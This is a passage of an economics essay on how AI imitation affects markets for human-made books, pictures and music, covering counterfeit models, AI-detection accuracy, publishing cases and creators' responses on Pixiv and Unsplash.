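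False labels also threaten any premium for human-made work. *But Can You Draw It Live?* (2026) describes an experiment by Grassini and Koivisto in which participants could not reliably identify AI images and on the whole preferred them to human ones. Yet they gave lower ratings to images they believed were AI-made, even when a human had made them. The premium therefore depends on people believing that a work is human-made, and a seller can encourage that belief by labeling an AI picture "human-made". The label is free to add, though the seller risks getting caught.

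Suppose a buyer would pay $20 extra for a portrait by a human artist but knows that half of the portraits labeled as human-made come from a machine. If the buyer can't tell them apart, the label is worth at most $10 extra, and honest artists receive the same reduced premium as dishonest ones. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) states that "if authenticity is not verifiable, it cannot reliably be purchased". It proposes starting with personal knowledge, such as commissioning work directly from a known maker, and then using formal certification when personal knowledge reaches too few people. Some communities that trade in commissioned digital art already ask artists suspected of using AI to draw live.

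The premium can be large when buyers can verify the person behind the work. OnlyFans, a subscription site best known for pornography, checks its sellers' identities. According to *The OnlyFans Economy*, an essay in the Virginia Law Review, it paid them more than $5.8 billion in 2024, even though AI-generated pornography was already widespread. Most of these customers presumably aren't trying to impress anyone, so verified authorship can be worth paying for even without status. But the essay also warns that such a market favours people who are already famous and the platforms that do the checking. OnlyFans took in $7.22 billion that year, so it kept about a fifth.

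## What happens when buyers cannot tell imitation from original

Someone who buys a fake watch thinking it is real may blame the brand when it stops. Once buyers know that fakes can pass as real, they also become wary of real watches, so the maker can lose money even on sales it doesn't lose to counterfeiters.

### Why hidden quality needs a premium

Grossman and Shapiro (1986), in *Counterfeit-Product Trade*, analyse deceptive fakes with a second model, which they published in final form in 1988. Their example is blue jeans. Buyers can't judge how well a pair is made until they have worn it, so a firm could promise good jeans and deliver poor ones. It would make a large profit once and then lose its customers. An honest firm earns less on each pair but keeps earning it. Buyers therefore believe a promise of quality only if the price is high enough to make honesty the better business:

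p ≥ c(q) + r[c(q) − c(q₀)]

Here p is the price, c(q) is the cost of making a pair of the promised quality, and c(q₀) is the cost of making a pair barely good enough to sell. The rate r is the interest over the time buyers take to find out what they bought. Suppose good jeans cost $10 to make, poor ones cost $4, and interest is 10 percent a year. The price has to be at least $10.05 if buyers find out within a month, $11.33 if they take two years, and about $48 if they take twenty. The premium over cost is the firm's return on its reputation.

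Fakes reduce that return. If a share s of the jeans with a certain label are fake, a buyer expects an average quality of (1 − s)q + sq₀ and will pay less for the label. The brand also loses sales to the fakes, and some buyers who are disappointed by a fake blame the brand. If buyers will no longer pay the minimum price in the formula, even an honest firm does better by cutting quality. Under some conditions, the market for good jeans collapses. Grossman and Shapiro give the real example of Louis Vuitton, which left the Italian handbag market after intense competition from counterfeiters.

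Unlike fake status goods, fakes that deceive buyers always lower welfare if new brands can enter the market freely. If the number of brands is fixed, these fakes may raise welfare by pushing brands to improve products whose quality was lower than buyers would have chosen with full information.

Counterfeiters in the model keep entering the market until the price of a fake, multiplied by its chance of getting past customs, equals the cost of making it. If a fake sells for $10 and costs $6 to make, they stop entering once customs officers seize 40 percent of fakes. If it costs 10 cents to make, officers would have to seize 99 percent to stop them.

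AI also changes how long buyers take to find out what they bought. Buyers of bad jeans find out when the jeans fall apart, but a reader may never learn that AI wrote a novel. In that case r grows without limit, and no premium can guarantee that a human wrote the novel. A novelist who secretly switched to AI would save most of the cost of writing and keep every reader who didn't notice.

### When honest makers leave

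The firms in Grossman and Shapiro's model sell repeatedly to the same customers. The economist George Akerlof, by contrast, studied sellers with no reputation to lose. His example was the second-hand car market, where the seller knows whether a car is a "lemon" and the buyer doesn't. De Cooman's *The Economic Consequences of Generative AI on the Art Market* applies Akerlof's theory to pictures made with AI.

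Suppose a genuine illustration is worth $10 to a buyer and a fake is worth $2. If one in four is fake and buyers can't tell which, they will pay at most $8. An artist whose costs are $9 would have sold at $10 but now leaves the market. Say 100 illustrations were on sale, and 25 of the 75 genuine ones came from artists like this. After they leave, a third of the remaining pictures are fake and the price falls to $7.33. Imitators still receive that much for pictures worth $2, but artists with costs of $7.50 now leave too.

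Cheap AI generation can start the same process before any artist leaves. If the market contains 100 fakes instead of 25 alongside the 75 genuine illustrations, the price is $5.43.

De Cooman uses the painting *Salvator Mundi* to show how much authentication can affect a price. It sold for about $60 in the 1950s as a copy by one of Leonardo da Vinci's students, and for $450.3 million in 2017 after experts attributed it to Leonardo himself.

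Some book buyers already suspect that AI wrote what they bought. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) analysed 863 critical reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers. Reviewers suspected AI authorship in 4.4 percent of the reviews, and in 13 of the 37 reviews of books about generative AI. Some gave evidence, such as an author who didn't seem to exist or passages that looked like pasted ChatGPT replies. Others used "AI-generated" to mean formulaic, which can hurt an author who wrote every word. One book had 4.1 stars even though half of its critical reviews mentioned AI, so a shopper who looked only at the rating would have had no warning.

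### False names and hidden AI

An imitator can deceive buyers about who made a work or how it was made. A generated book with a living novelist's name on the cover is a deceptive counterfeit in the ordinary sense. So is a generated song that someone places on a musician's streaming profile, where followers will take it for a new release. A disappointed customer then blames the novelist or musician. An author who publishes AI text under their own name or a pen name without disclosing it deceives buyers about how the work was made, which harms those who value human authorship.

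The best-known case of suspected concealment is Mia Ballard's horror novel *Shy Girl*. Ballard self-published it in February 2025, according to The Washington Times (2026), and Hachette brought out a British edition that November. Readers complained about the prose for months. On March 19, 2026, a day after The New York Times showed Hachette evidence of AI use, the publisher cancelled the American edition planned for that spring. It also withdrew the British edition, which had sold 1,800 printed copies, according to The Nightly's *Buzzy Horror novel Shy Girl cancelled for AI use*.

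Hachette already asked its authors to disclose any use of AI (countercraft, *What It Means that Hachette Just Canceled an AI Novel*). A detection program rated the horror novel *Shy Girl* 78 percent AI-generated (Dunne, *Major publisher Hachette pulls horror novel 'Shy Girl' over AI allegations*). Ballard, its author, said that the writing was original and that a friend who edited the book had used AI without her knowledge. She also said she was pursuing legal action (Publishers Weekly, *While AI Discourse Rages, Publishing Has More Questions Than Answers*, 2026). Even if the detection score is right, it can't show whether Ballard or the friend used the AI.

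A second novel, Thélyson Orélien's *C'était ça ou mourir*, lost its publisher although no one had established how it was written. It dropped out of contention for the Prix Goncourt, France's leading literary prize, in October 2026 over allegations of AI use and separate claims of plagiarism. Orélien began compiling evidence of having written it unaided, then gave up (Entangled Text, *Quebec author drops effort to prove novel was not written*, 2026). The Canadian publisher Boréal ended the relationship after an outside analysis found traces of AI-related markers in the metadata of some files. But Boréal said it could not establish how AI had been used and that there might never be a definitive answer (Entangled Text, *Canadian publisher Boréal cuts ties with author*, 2026). In November the German publisher Rowohlt cancelled its edition too.

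Suspicion also falls on people who turn out to be innocent. In May 2026 critics accused a contender for the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI. The magazine Granta, which had published the story, was widely mocked for asking the AI model Claude whether AI had written it. The organisers cleared the author, who went on to win.

### How well people and software can tell

Most readers do little better than chance at telling AI-written text from human writing. Dibia cites six experiments with 4,600 participants, who correctly identified AI-written personal profiles 50 to 52 percent of the time. In another study, training people to spot text from the early model GPT-3 raised their accuracy only to about 55 percent. People who use AI for writing every day do much better, at least with non-fiction.

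AI-detection software used to be dangerous to rely on. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) describes a test of seven detectors on 91 human-written English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61.3 percent of the essays as AI-written. After the researchers had an AI system revise the essays, the rate fell to 11.6 percent, so using AI made the writing look more human to the detectors.

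Current detectors are far better. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) compared the commercial detector Pangram 4.1 with general AI models that received only a text and a prompt. One team member works at Pangram. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested detectors on research abstracts before and after the abstracts went through a "humanizer", a program that rewords AI text to make it look human.

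| Test | Detector | Human texts wrongly flagged | AI texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desai and colleagues, 24 collections of texts | Pangram 4.1 | 0 of 9,687 | About 3% |
| Same texts | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1 of 9,687 | About 3% |
| *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, abstracts from 2013–15 | Pangram | 0% | 19.4% |
| Same abstracts after rewording | Pangram | Not applicable | 98.5% |

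Detectors are therefore likely to catch unaltered AI text but may miss text that has been reworded. Chakrabarty and colleagues note that the version of Pangram they used, from May 2026, catches more reworded text than earlier versions. Models fine-tuned on one author produce the most convincing imitations, and GPTZero, an independent detector, rated their text as more human than Pangram did (Chakrabarty and colleagues).

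False alarms may be more common on new writing. When Desai and colleagues ran general AI models on recent news articles that Pangram had labelled human, the models flagged between 0.5 and 5 percent as AI-written. Some of those flags may have been correct, so these are not confirmed errors. Suppose a publisher receives 10,000 manuscripts, 1,000 of them AI-written, and its detector catches 97 percent of those. At a false-positive rate of 0.04 percent, the figure Chakrabarty and colleagues report for their version of Pangram, the detector would wrongly flag about four manuscripts. At 5 percent, it would wrongly flag 450, nearly a third of everything it flags.

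Texts written by a human with some help from AI are the hardest to classify. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* found that Pangram flagged 64 to 80 percent of human abstracts that AI had only lightly edited, and GPTZero flagged 38 to 49 percent. Whether these flags are errors depends on whether the buyer objects to light AI editing. A person can also retell a model's plot in their own words. In a small sample of such texts, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the ideas as AI's 98 percent of the time, but Gemini 4 Argon only 30 percent.

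Listeners do no better than readers at telling AI work from human work. In *Echoes of Humanity* (2025), people who heard a randomly chosen pair of songs, one human and one AI-generated, picked out the AI song no more often than chance. A survey by Deezer and Ipsos reported that AI fools 97 percent of music fans (*Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025)). The survey presumably counted anyone who misjudged at least one of several songs, since random guesses about a single song would be wrong only half the time.

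Participants in Grassini and Koivisto's experiment could not reliably tell AI images from human-made ones either, but professionals sometimes can. In November 2026, after two artists flagged the cover of Ilona Andrews's *This Crown Will Not Rule Me* in Instagram comments, the publisher Tor withdrew it and confirmed that it contained AI-generated material. The author's and cover artist's contracts had both banned AI, according to Entangled Text's *Tor pulls Ilona Andrews cover after finding generative AI* (2026).

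### What makes a signal credible

An honest seller can try to distinguish original work from imitations with a signal, such as a certificate. The signal works only if it costs imitators more than it costs originators. In the illustration example, a certificate that buyers trust would raise the price of a genuine picture to $10. The artist with costs of $9 can afford to pay up to $1 for it. An imitator who obtained one could sell a $2 picture for $10, so the certificate has to cost imitators more than $8.

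Qian (2012), in *Brand Management and Strategies Against Counterfeits*, models the signals a brand can use. In the model, expert shoppers recognise a fake, but novices can't tell it from the genuine product when both sell at the same price. A counterfeiter can therefore match the genuine product's price and fool the novices, or charge less and sell openly to bargain hunters.

A brand can sometimes get counterfeiters to sell their goods openly as fakes by raising its own price. Suppose genuine shoes cost $40. A counterfeiter could sell 100 fakes to novices as genuine at that price, for $4,000, or 300 openly as fakes at $10, for $3,000, so deception earns more. If the brand charges $60, perhaps only 50 novices will buy a fake at that price, for $3,000, while 350 bargain hunters will buy an open fake at $12, for $4,200, so the counterfeiter earns more by selling openly.

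Qian found some evidence of this among the Chinese shoe brands described earlier. Where the fakes were poor, genuine prices rose beyond what higher costs explained, by about 4 percent for high-end shoes and 6 percent for low-end ones. Where the fakes were better, the rise was only about 1 percent. A Pfizer manager in Shanghai similarly said that if the government got rid of counterfeit medicines, Pfizer would have to lower its prices, because customers would stop paying extra for authenticity.

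In the AI era, a high price is a poor signal that a novel is genuine, because any seller can set one. It deters deception only if enough shoppers recognise fakes and refuse to pay the genuine price for them. Readers who guess at random can't recognise fakes, but a bookshop could do it for them by running every title through a good detector.

Holograms and special packaging add to the cost of every fake that a counterfeiter tries to pass off. Chinese wholesalers and retailers had also been buying from counterfeiters who posed as a brand's sales representatives, so brands opened their own licensed stores. One manager told Qian that counterfeiters would not copy the stores, because having a store would make them easy to track down.

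In Qian's data, each additional store was associated with a drop in fake sales the following year equal to about 2 percent of genuine sales. An extra 10,000 yuan (about $1,250) spent on enforcement was associated with a 0.3 percent drop in the value of fake sales. These estimates are less reliable than Qian's estimates of how fakes affected sales, because brands chose when to open stores and often took several measures at once. The measures did not eliminate fakes, and Qian concludes that private enforcement seems less effective than the government monitoring it replaced. In the model's simulations, spending on signals makes society better off when most shoppers are novices, but wastes money when few are.

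### Signals for books, pictures and songs

A hologram can protect a signed print, but an imitator can copy an on-screen "human-made" badge in seconds because it is only a picture. The badge needs a link to a record that the imitator can't alter.

An author's own website is the nearest equivalent of a company store. Readers who buy there can be fairly sure whose book they are getting, but most of them already know the author. New readers usually start at a large marketplace. Shoe stores were also hard to fake because they required rent and a fixed address. A website requires neither, so it is weak evidence of authenticity for readers who don't already know the author.

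A simpler remedy for false names is for a marketplace or streaming service to keep a registry of names and list a new title or song only after the name's owner approves it. The real author could approve it with a click, while an imitator would have to break into the author's account. The registry would still need a way to handle two people who share a name, and it would not stop people from publishing AI text under a new name. The prolific romance writer Coral Hart uses 21 pen names, according to Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026).

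A certification mark is a trademark that an independent body licenses to anyone who meets its standard. If the body takes each author's word, an imitator can get the mark as easily as an originator. Inspection is now affordable, since the AI detector Pangram's standard price of 5 cents per 100 words comes to $50 for a 100,000-word novel, but an imitator can reword the text first. The body also has to decide how much AI use to allow. De Cooman suggests borrowing from customs law, which assigns a product to the country of its last substantial processing. A work would count as human-made only if the human's part was substantial compared with the machine's. This principle is sensible, but detectors disagree most about lightly edited text.

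Records of work in progress can help in such cases, because honest authors produce drafts anyway, while an imitator has to fake them. When an agent reportedly dropped Kathryn O'Connor Mertens's novel *Wild Horse Country* in November 2026, Mertens denied using AI and offered drafts, handwritten notes and research as proof (The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*). After the Tor affair, Ilona Andrews plans to ask for the project files behind every commissioned painting. But AI can write plausible drafts, and some honest authors keep none. De Cooman notes that artists can film themselves painting, but a film of someone typing proves nothing, because the words may have come from elsewhere.

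De Cooman also proposes that AI systems watermark their output, which would take the decision away from the seller. An imitator could still use a system that doesn't add watermarks, so a missing watermark would not prove that a human did the work.

Of all these remedies, disclosure rules give people the least incentive to comply. Amazon requires self-publishing authors to report their use of AI, yet none of the novels that Chakrabarty and colleagues studied contained a disclosure. Hart publicly advises authors to keep quiet about using it. In 13 experiments that Dibia cites, people trusted those who disclosed AI use less, even when they had already suspected it. People who disclose their use of AI therefore lose trust that they would have kept by hiding it, unless someone found out.

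A penalty can reverse this only if detection is reliable. In the illustration example, an imitator gains $6 by selling a $2 picture for $8. If a detector catches 97 percent of fakes, a penalty of just over $6 removes the gain. If it catches only 1.5 percent, as Pangram did with reworded abstracts, the penalty has to be $400. Ballard lost a contract with a major publisher and Orélien lost two, but someone who publishes under 21 pen names can abandon one and keep using the other 20.

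## How originators change what they make when imitation spreads

An illustrator whose style an image generator can copy could spend longer on each picture, which might keep the originals better than the copies. The illustrator could also switch to work that generators do badly, and perhaps avoid the competition altogether. Other options are to give pictures away and earn money from prints, lessons or a paid fan club, or to make fewer pictures.

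Each choice affects a different part of the investment condition. Originators who spend longer on a work raise its first-copy cost in the hope of a higher retained share. Those who switch to other work are looking for a market where the retained share is still high. Prints and lessons are complementary goods, which people buy more of when they like the original, and an imitator can't easily take the income from them. If none of these options is profitable, the originator produces less, which copyright exists to prevent.

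### What shoe brands did when fakes arrived

Most of the evidence that imitation can spur investment comes from the Chinese shoe brands described earlier, which lost most of their official protection against counterfeiters in 1995. Qian (2008), in *Impacts of Entry by Counterfeiters*, found that the less protected brands improved their shoes, policed the market themselves, opened their own shops and raised their prices.

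An earlier draft, *Pricing and Marketing Impacts of Entry by Counterfeiters and Imitators* (Qian 2006), follows the response over time. Many brands cut prices slightly when the fakes appeared, then raised them about two years later. Brands without fakes showed no such jump, and the fakes themselves stayed at about the same price. When Qian allowed each brand to respond at its own pace, the estimated price rise averaged 51 percent. Only about 2 percent remained after accounting for production costs, so nearly all of the rise reflected better shoes. The size of the increase is uncertain, because a separate test with more controls gave smaller increases of about 10 percent for high-end shoes and 3 percent for mid-range shoes, and no clear change at the low end.

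Before the fakes arrived, all the companies used domestic machinery. Afterwards many imported Italian production lines and machines that press patterns into leather, and some began using crocodile, snake or kangaroo skin. The companies also started paying their own staff to look for counterfeits. Advertising spending did not change significantly. Qian suggests two effects may have cancelled out, since fakes advertised the brands but also gave them a reputation for poor quality that the companies had to correct.

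The brands had competed with one another for years without making such upgrades. One plausible reason fakes had a stronger effect is that, unlike rivals' shoes, they carry the brand's own name and make it less informative to buyers. The brand can restore the name's value only by making the genuine shoe recognisably different.

Investing kept these brands in business, but Qian found no significant effect on their profits. This fits the retained share of about 1 calculated earlier for high-end shoes. However, the price records conflict with the sales figures behind that calculation, in which the value of high-end sales rose by less than the number of pairs, so it is unclear whether brands earned more or less per pair. Brands that counterfeiting had already put out of business could not have answered Qian's survey, and their absence would make investment look more successful than it was.

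### Why the money went into looks

*Untangling Searchable and Experiential Quality Responses to Counterfeits* (Qian, Gong and Chen, 2013; final version 2015) distinguishes two kinds of product quality. Buyers can judge searchable quality, such as a shoe's leather and stitching, before they pay. They discover experiential quality, such as cushioning or grip, only by using the product.

After the fakes arrived, the shoe brands' catalogues described significantly better surface materials and appearance, but little or no improvement in cushioning, sturdiness or flexibility. The catalogues are weaker evidence on comfort than on materials because, as Qian notes, companies always describe their shoes as comfortable and versatile. A real improvement in comfort might therefore not show up.

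The theory still gives a good reason to expect the pattern. Suppose some shoppers can't recognise a fake that looks like the genuine shoe and costs the same. Better cushioning won't lead them to choose the genuine pair, because they can't feel the difference until they have worn the shoes, but patterned crocodile leather can, as long as counterfeiters can't match it as cheaply.

Suppose, for example, that each unit of visible or hidden quality adds 50 cents to the brand's cost of making a pair, and that the keenest buyer would pay $1 for it. A counterfeiter can add visible quality too, but for 75 cents a unit. With the same development costs throughout, the equations of Qian and colleagues imply that a brand trying to stand out from fakes adds 9 percent more visible quality and 52 percent less hidden quality than it would as a monopolist.

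In the model, the brand tolerates fakes while they are rare or fool few shoppers, because standing out would cost more than the lost sales. It invests in visible quality once enough shoppers risk buying a fake by mistake, provided it can add that quality more cheaply than the counterfeiter can. Without that advantage, neither invests beyond the minimum.

This last condition is a serious problem for anyone competing with AI. Buyers judge a picture's lighting, detail and smooth finish at a glance, and an image generator supplies all three for a few cents. An illustrator who responds by adding polish is investing where they have no cost advantage. It makes more sense to invest in things customers can check in advance and a generator can't provide cheaply, such as a live drawing session or a consultation about what the customer wants.

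Imitation can also reduce the kinds of quality that buyers can't check before they buy. Readers of a travel guide can look at its cover and sample its prose beforehand, but they can't tell whether the author visited a hotel until they get there. If many cheap guides enter the market and buyers can't tell which authors travelled, the model implies that publishers will spend more on covers and less on travel.

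Whether buyers benefit from the shift depends on how much they value appearance. In a University of British Columbia news release, Qian said that better-looking products benefit fashion buyers, who pay partly for appearance. Drug companies that redesign their pills to foil counterfeiters, however, spend money without improving patients' health.

### Why recorded music held up and Indian film did not

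Piracy is a harder test of whether originators keep investing, because a pirated song or film is nearly as good as the original. Creators can't stay ahead of pirated copies by improving their work, because the improvements will be copied too.

Waldfogel (2012), in *Copyright Protection, Technological Change, and the Quality of New Products*, asked whether good new music became scarcer after Napster, the service that made file-sharing popular in 1999. He compared years by how many of their albums appeared on critics' later lists of the best music, and by how much people kept buying and playing each year's music as it aged. He did not rely on the number of new releases, because most find almost no audience. None of his measures declined after Napster, although the industry's revenue fell steeply.

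Video recorders and cable television spread through India between 1985 and 2000 and made it easy to watch films without paying their producers. In *Piracy and New Product Creation*, Telang and Waldfogel (2018) found that revenue fell and producers made fewer films.

The main difference was that digital technology lowered the first-copy cost of music as well as making it easier to copy, while the video recorder only made films easier to copy. Suppose an album and a film each cost $1 million to make and would earn $1.2 million without piracy. If piracy takes 30 percent of the revenue, each earns $840,000, and neither is worth making at the old cost. But if home recording cuts the album's cost to $500,000, the album still makes a profit.

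Both studies leave some room for doubt. Good music might have become even more plentiful if costs had fallen without piracy, and Waldfogel's measures can't show how much more. In India, some people may have stopped going to the cinema because cable offered other things to watch. Still, falling costs explain both results better than the idea that creators generally ignore lost revenue, since Indian producers did respond to it.

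Musicians could also sell a complementary product, concerts. Mortimer and colleagues traced a rise in concert revenue to file-sharing, but the gains went to lesser-known artists, while stars, who were already well known, gained little. Film producers had no comparable product, because the closest thing to a concert was a cinema screening, and a pirated cassette directly replaced that.

Complementary goods protect artists less against style imitations that name no source, because such imitations don't lead new customers to the artist as a shared song does. These goods protect beginners least, since beginners have no existing audience to sell them to.

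### How illustrators responded on Pixiv

On the Japanese art site Pixiv, illustrators post pictures for free and earn money from later sales, such as subscriptions, commissions and printed collections. On October 3, 2022, the AI writing service NovelAI released an image generator that was unusually good at anime and manga styles and cost as little as $10 a month. By November, AI accounted for about 22 percent of new illustrations on Pixiv but only 4 percent of comics. The generator could draw an attractive character, but it couldn't keep the hair and clothes the same from one panel to the next.

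Kim and colleagues used that weakness to estimate how AI affected people who were already posting. Like Goldberg and Lam, they used difference-in-differences, with comic artists as the comparison group. The two groups' uploads had followed similar trends beforehand.

| Illustrators or illustrations on Pixiv | Change relative to comics |
|---|---|
| Uploads, all illustrators | −10.1% |
| Uploads, most productive 1% | About −15% |
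| Uploads, rest of the more productive half | −7% to −10% |
| Uploads, less productive half | About +7% |
| Bookmarks per illustration | −28.5% to −32.4% |

The average illustrator had been posting about one and a half pictures a month, so a 10.1 percent fall means about one fewer picture every six months. Attention fell much further. Viewers bookmark pictures to save them to a personal collection, and illustrators need that kind of interest to sell subscriptions and commissions. AI images therefore threaten the value of free pictures as advertising for paid work.

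Direct competition seems to explain much of the lost attention. Most Pixiv illustrations are fan art of existing franchises such as Pokémon, and AI users favoured some franchises over others. The trend that Kim and colleagues estimate implies that a picture in a franchise where monthly AI posts equalled 50 percent of earlier output got about 38 percent fewer bookmarks than it would have in a franchise where they equalled 10 percent. The corresponding difference in uploads is only about 6 percent, and the evidence for it is statistically weak.

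The illustrators most exposed to AI also slightly changed what they posted. Before the launch, about 20 percent of their tags, the labels that help viewers find a picture, were ones that AI users later favoured. After the launch, that share fell by about 2 percentage points. Some illustrators may have changed only the labels and not the pictures. Illustrators also began drawing for more franchises if the ones they drew for attracted the most AI images, which reduced the risk that AI would crowd all of their franchises at once.

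The estimates imply that illustrators who regularly linked to shops or subscription pages kept up their uploads about 6 percent better than other illustrators did. They still fell further behind comparable comic artists. Their uploads fell by 14.3 percent relative to those of comic artists who also linked to such pages, while other illustrators' uploads fell by 9.4 percent relative to those of other comic artists. The first gap was larger because the commercial comic artists had raised their uploads by about 12 percent relative to other comic artists, perhaps by expanding into work that AI had not yet reached.

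The data cover only the first six months, and comics were probably safe only temporarily. Newer image generators are much better at keeping a character consistent, so an illustrator who moved into comics in 2023 gained some lead time but no lasting protection.

### Photographers who withheld their work

Some creators object to having their work used to train AI, whether or not the results compete with them. In 2020 the free stock-photo site Unsplash released 25,000 images for training commercial AI systems. Peukert and colleagues (2024), in *AI and the Dynamic Supply of Training Data*, compared photographers whose pictures were in the release with photographers whose pictures were not. The two groups had behaved similarly before the release. Afterwards, the photographers whose pictures were included uploaded about 40 percent fewer new images than the others and were more likely to leave the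 site, according to Esade's *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on*.

The reaction grew stronger after August 2022, when image generators became widely available. Professionals reacted more than casual contributors. Affected photographers were also three times as likely to join Unsplash+, a paid service that bars AI training on its images, so some were still willing to supply pictures on different terms.

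The gap between the two groups of Unsplash photographers shows how people respond when they learn that their own pictures have become training material. Both groups faced competition from image generators, so competition alone does not explain the gap. This result therefore measures something different from the fall in uploads on Pixiv. It also covers only what the photographers published on Unsplash. Their Instagram activity did not change significantly, which suggests that they did not simply move their uploads there, but they may have kept taking pictures for clients or for themselves.

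Kim and colleagues point out that Peukert's team studied photographers whose work the site's editors had selected, and that successful creators react more strongly than most. The 40 percent fall is therefore a poor guide to how the average contributor reacted. It matters more for the supply of good pictures, because editors had selected work by the people who withdrew. Esade reports that over three years the release reduced the variety of new images by about 4 percent and increased repetition by 2.5 percent.

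### When it pays to make worse work

Creators can also keep up their output but put less effort into each piece. Reimers and Waldfogel report that established creators who faced competition from AI sacrificed quality in an experiment by Chen and colleagues (*Better Technology, Worse Motivation*, 2025). The shoe brands, by contrast, improved at least the visible parts of their product.

Both responses can make sense, depending on how imitation changes the extra amount buyers will pay for careful work. Suppose an illustrator can spend 20 hours on a careful picture that sells for $800, or 10 hours on a quick one that sells for $300. The careful picture pays $40 an hour and the quick one $30. If AI can imitate both, their prices might fall to $450 and $250. The careful picture then pays $22.50 an hour and the quick one $25, so the illustrator does better by rushing. If AI can imitate only the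 quick picture, its price might fall to $50 while the careful one still sells for $700. The careful picture then pays $35 an hour and the quick one $5, so the illustrator does much better by taking care.

The poor quality of the Chinese fakes favoured careful work in the same way. As AI imitations improve, the incentive to rush should grow. In theory, originators also have a reason to make less effort because some of the benefit goes to rivals whose AI tools draw on their work (Ohayon, Taitler and Ben-Porat, *Content Creation with Spillovers*, 2026).

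Such a decline has not yet appeared in markets. Reimers and Waldfogel found that the quality of human-written books, measured by readers' use of them, stayed about the same through 2025. But average quality can stay the same even when the people writing the books change.

### Established artists

Established artists can use AI themselves, and how much they do so may explain why book authors have maintained their output while illustrators have cut theirs. Reimers and Waldfogel report that 45 percent of 1,229 authors surveyed in April 2025, most of them self-published, used AI to assist with their work. On Pixiv, fewer than 0.5 percent of established illustrators switched to posting mainly AI images. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the survey includes authors who use AI only for research, while the Pixiv figure excludes illustrators who use it only for rough sketches. But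 the gap is large enough to suggest that many authors are getting some of the cost savings that musicians got from home recording, and that most illustrators in Pixiv's first months with AI were not.

Artists who don't want to use AI will probably do better selling something connected to themselves than adding polish to their work. Their audience already knows their name, so they can offer subscriptions, signed editions or teaching without relying on imitations to attract buyers. A natural next step is to keep more work behind a paywall, as the photographers who joined Unsplash+ did. The public then gets fewer free pictures, even if the artists work as much as before.

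### Firms with large first-copy costs

How much lost revenue a film studio or game developer can withstand depends largely on how much of its budget AI can cut. If AI replaces most of the animation and effects work, the studio can withstand a large loss, like the music industry after Napster. A studio that still spends most of its money on actors, locations and marketing is closer to the Indian producers, whose revenue fell while their costs stayed the same.

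These firms can afford to stay ahead of imitators by investing more, but the shoe evidence suggests that they will favour what audiences recognise before buying a ticket, such as a famous actor or a sequel to a known film. Viewers learn that an unknown writer's script is unusually good only by watching the film, so large firms could spend more while giving new writers fewer chances.

### Beginners

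Cheap AI tools help beginners get started. On Pixiv, the less productive half of established illustrators posted more after NovelAI's generator launched, and Kim and colleagues speculate that AI helped them with sketches and details. They also estimate that illustrators with five years' less experience on the site had about two and a half times the odds of switching to AI, though few switched at any level of experience. Reimers and Waldfogel found that inexperienced authors are also more likely to use AI.

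Competition from AI may also discourage some beginners. After Pixiv tightened its rules on AI images in May 2023, the number of people posting their first work recovered, according to *Understanding the Impact of AI Generated Content on Social Media* (2024). This evidence is only suggestive, because Pixiv applied the rules to everyone at once and other things may have drawn newcomers back. Established users were less easily discouraged. About 23,000 users with accounts at least five years old were still posting each month, about as many as before.

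For beginners who want to make a living, the larger danger is losing routine commissions, such as menu illustrations, simple icons and pictures for company newsletters. These jobs let illustrators earn money while they practise, but they are also among the easiest to give to an image generator. In a Japanese survey of about 300 illustrators, designers and other visual creators, 22 percent said that generative AI had reduced their income in the past year, and the most common reason was fewer orders from companies (Asia Business Daily's *AI Impact*). The survey covered creators at every career stage, so that figure doesn't show how much of the loss fell on beginners.

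Suppose an illustrator needs three years of practice before their own work sells, and living costs are $25,000 a year. If routine jobs bring in $20,000 a year, the illustrator needs another $15,000 from savings or family over the three years. If AI takes half of those jobs, that shortfall triples to $45,000, even if AI makes every finished picture cheaper to produce.

Some of the practice may become unnecessary. A beginner who learns to direct an image generator well might start selling sooner, much as a musician with a laptop no longer has to save up for studio time. But Burk's argument that cheaper creation compensates for cheaper imitation covers only the cost of making a work, not the cost of acquiring the judgement to make a good one. Employers could pay for that training instead, although a studio that does so risks losing the artist to a competitor. Any shortage of skilled artists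 would take years to appear, because those who learned on routine commissions before 2022 are still working.

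## Why enforcement works differently when imitation is nearly free

Originators can also try to keep imitations away from buyers, usually with help from a government or a large platform. Enforcement elasticity measures how well this works as the percentage change in imitation, or in sales of originals, for a one percent change in enforcement. If customs spends 10 percent more on inspections and the number of fakes on sale falls by 2 percent, the elasticity is −0.2.

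Researchers have measured the supply of fakes, people's use of pirated copies, and legal sales. Originators care most about legal sales, which may not rise when piracy falls, because someone who loses access to a free film may go without it. Most studies examine how people responded to a particular law or police raid. They don't measure the percentage by which enforcement rose, so their results are not strictly elasticities.

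### What seizure adds to the price of a fake

In Grossman and Shapiro's models, as described earlier, counterfeiters only just cover their costs. If a fake costs b to make and the authorities seize a share f of all fakes, its price, q, is therefore

q = b/(1 − f)

If a fake watch costs $20 to make, increasing the share of fakes seized from 10 to 20 percent raises the break-even price from $22.22 to $25.00. If a generated picture costs 4 cents to make, the same increase in the share seized raises its break-even price from 4.4 cents to 5 cents. Both prices rise by 12.5 percent, but someone choosing between the picture and a $10 illustration won't notice half a cent.

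The formula also implies that a one percent increase in f raises the fake's price by f/(1 − f) percent, whatever the fake costs to make. The price rises by 0.11 percent when officers seize a tenth of all fakes and by 1 percent when they seize half.

A fixed fine still raises the price of fakes when they cost almost nothing to make. If sellers also pay a fine of K for each fake that officers seize, the price becomes (b + fK)/(1 − f). With a $50 fine and a 10 percent chance of seizure, the fine adds $5.56 to the price of both the watch and the picture.

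Penalties are hard to collect from counterfeiters. Grossman and Shapiro treat the penalties that a brand can impose as negligible, because most counterfeiters are fly-by-night firms with no assets to seize. They cite a litigator who told Congress that many defendants form new corporations. Someone who sells AI-generated books can change pen names even more easily.

Authorities can also seize only goods that already exist. Grossman and Shapiro note that a counterfeiter who adds the false label only after passing inspection doesn't lose the cost of the label on confiscated goods. An image generator lets a seller postpone the whole cost by making the picture only after someone orders it.

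### Fewer inspectors and more fake shoes

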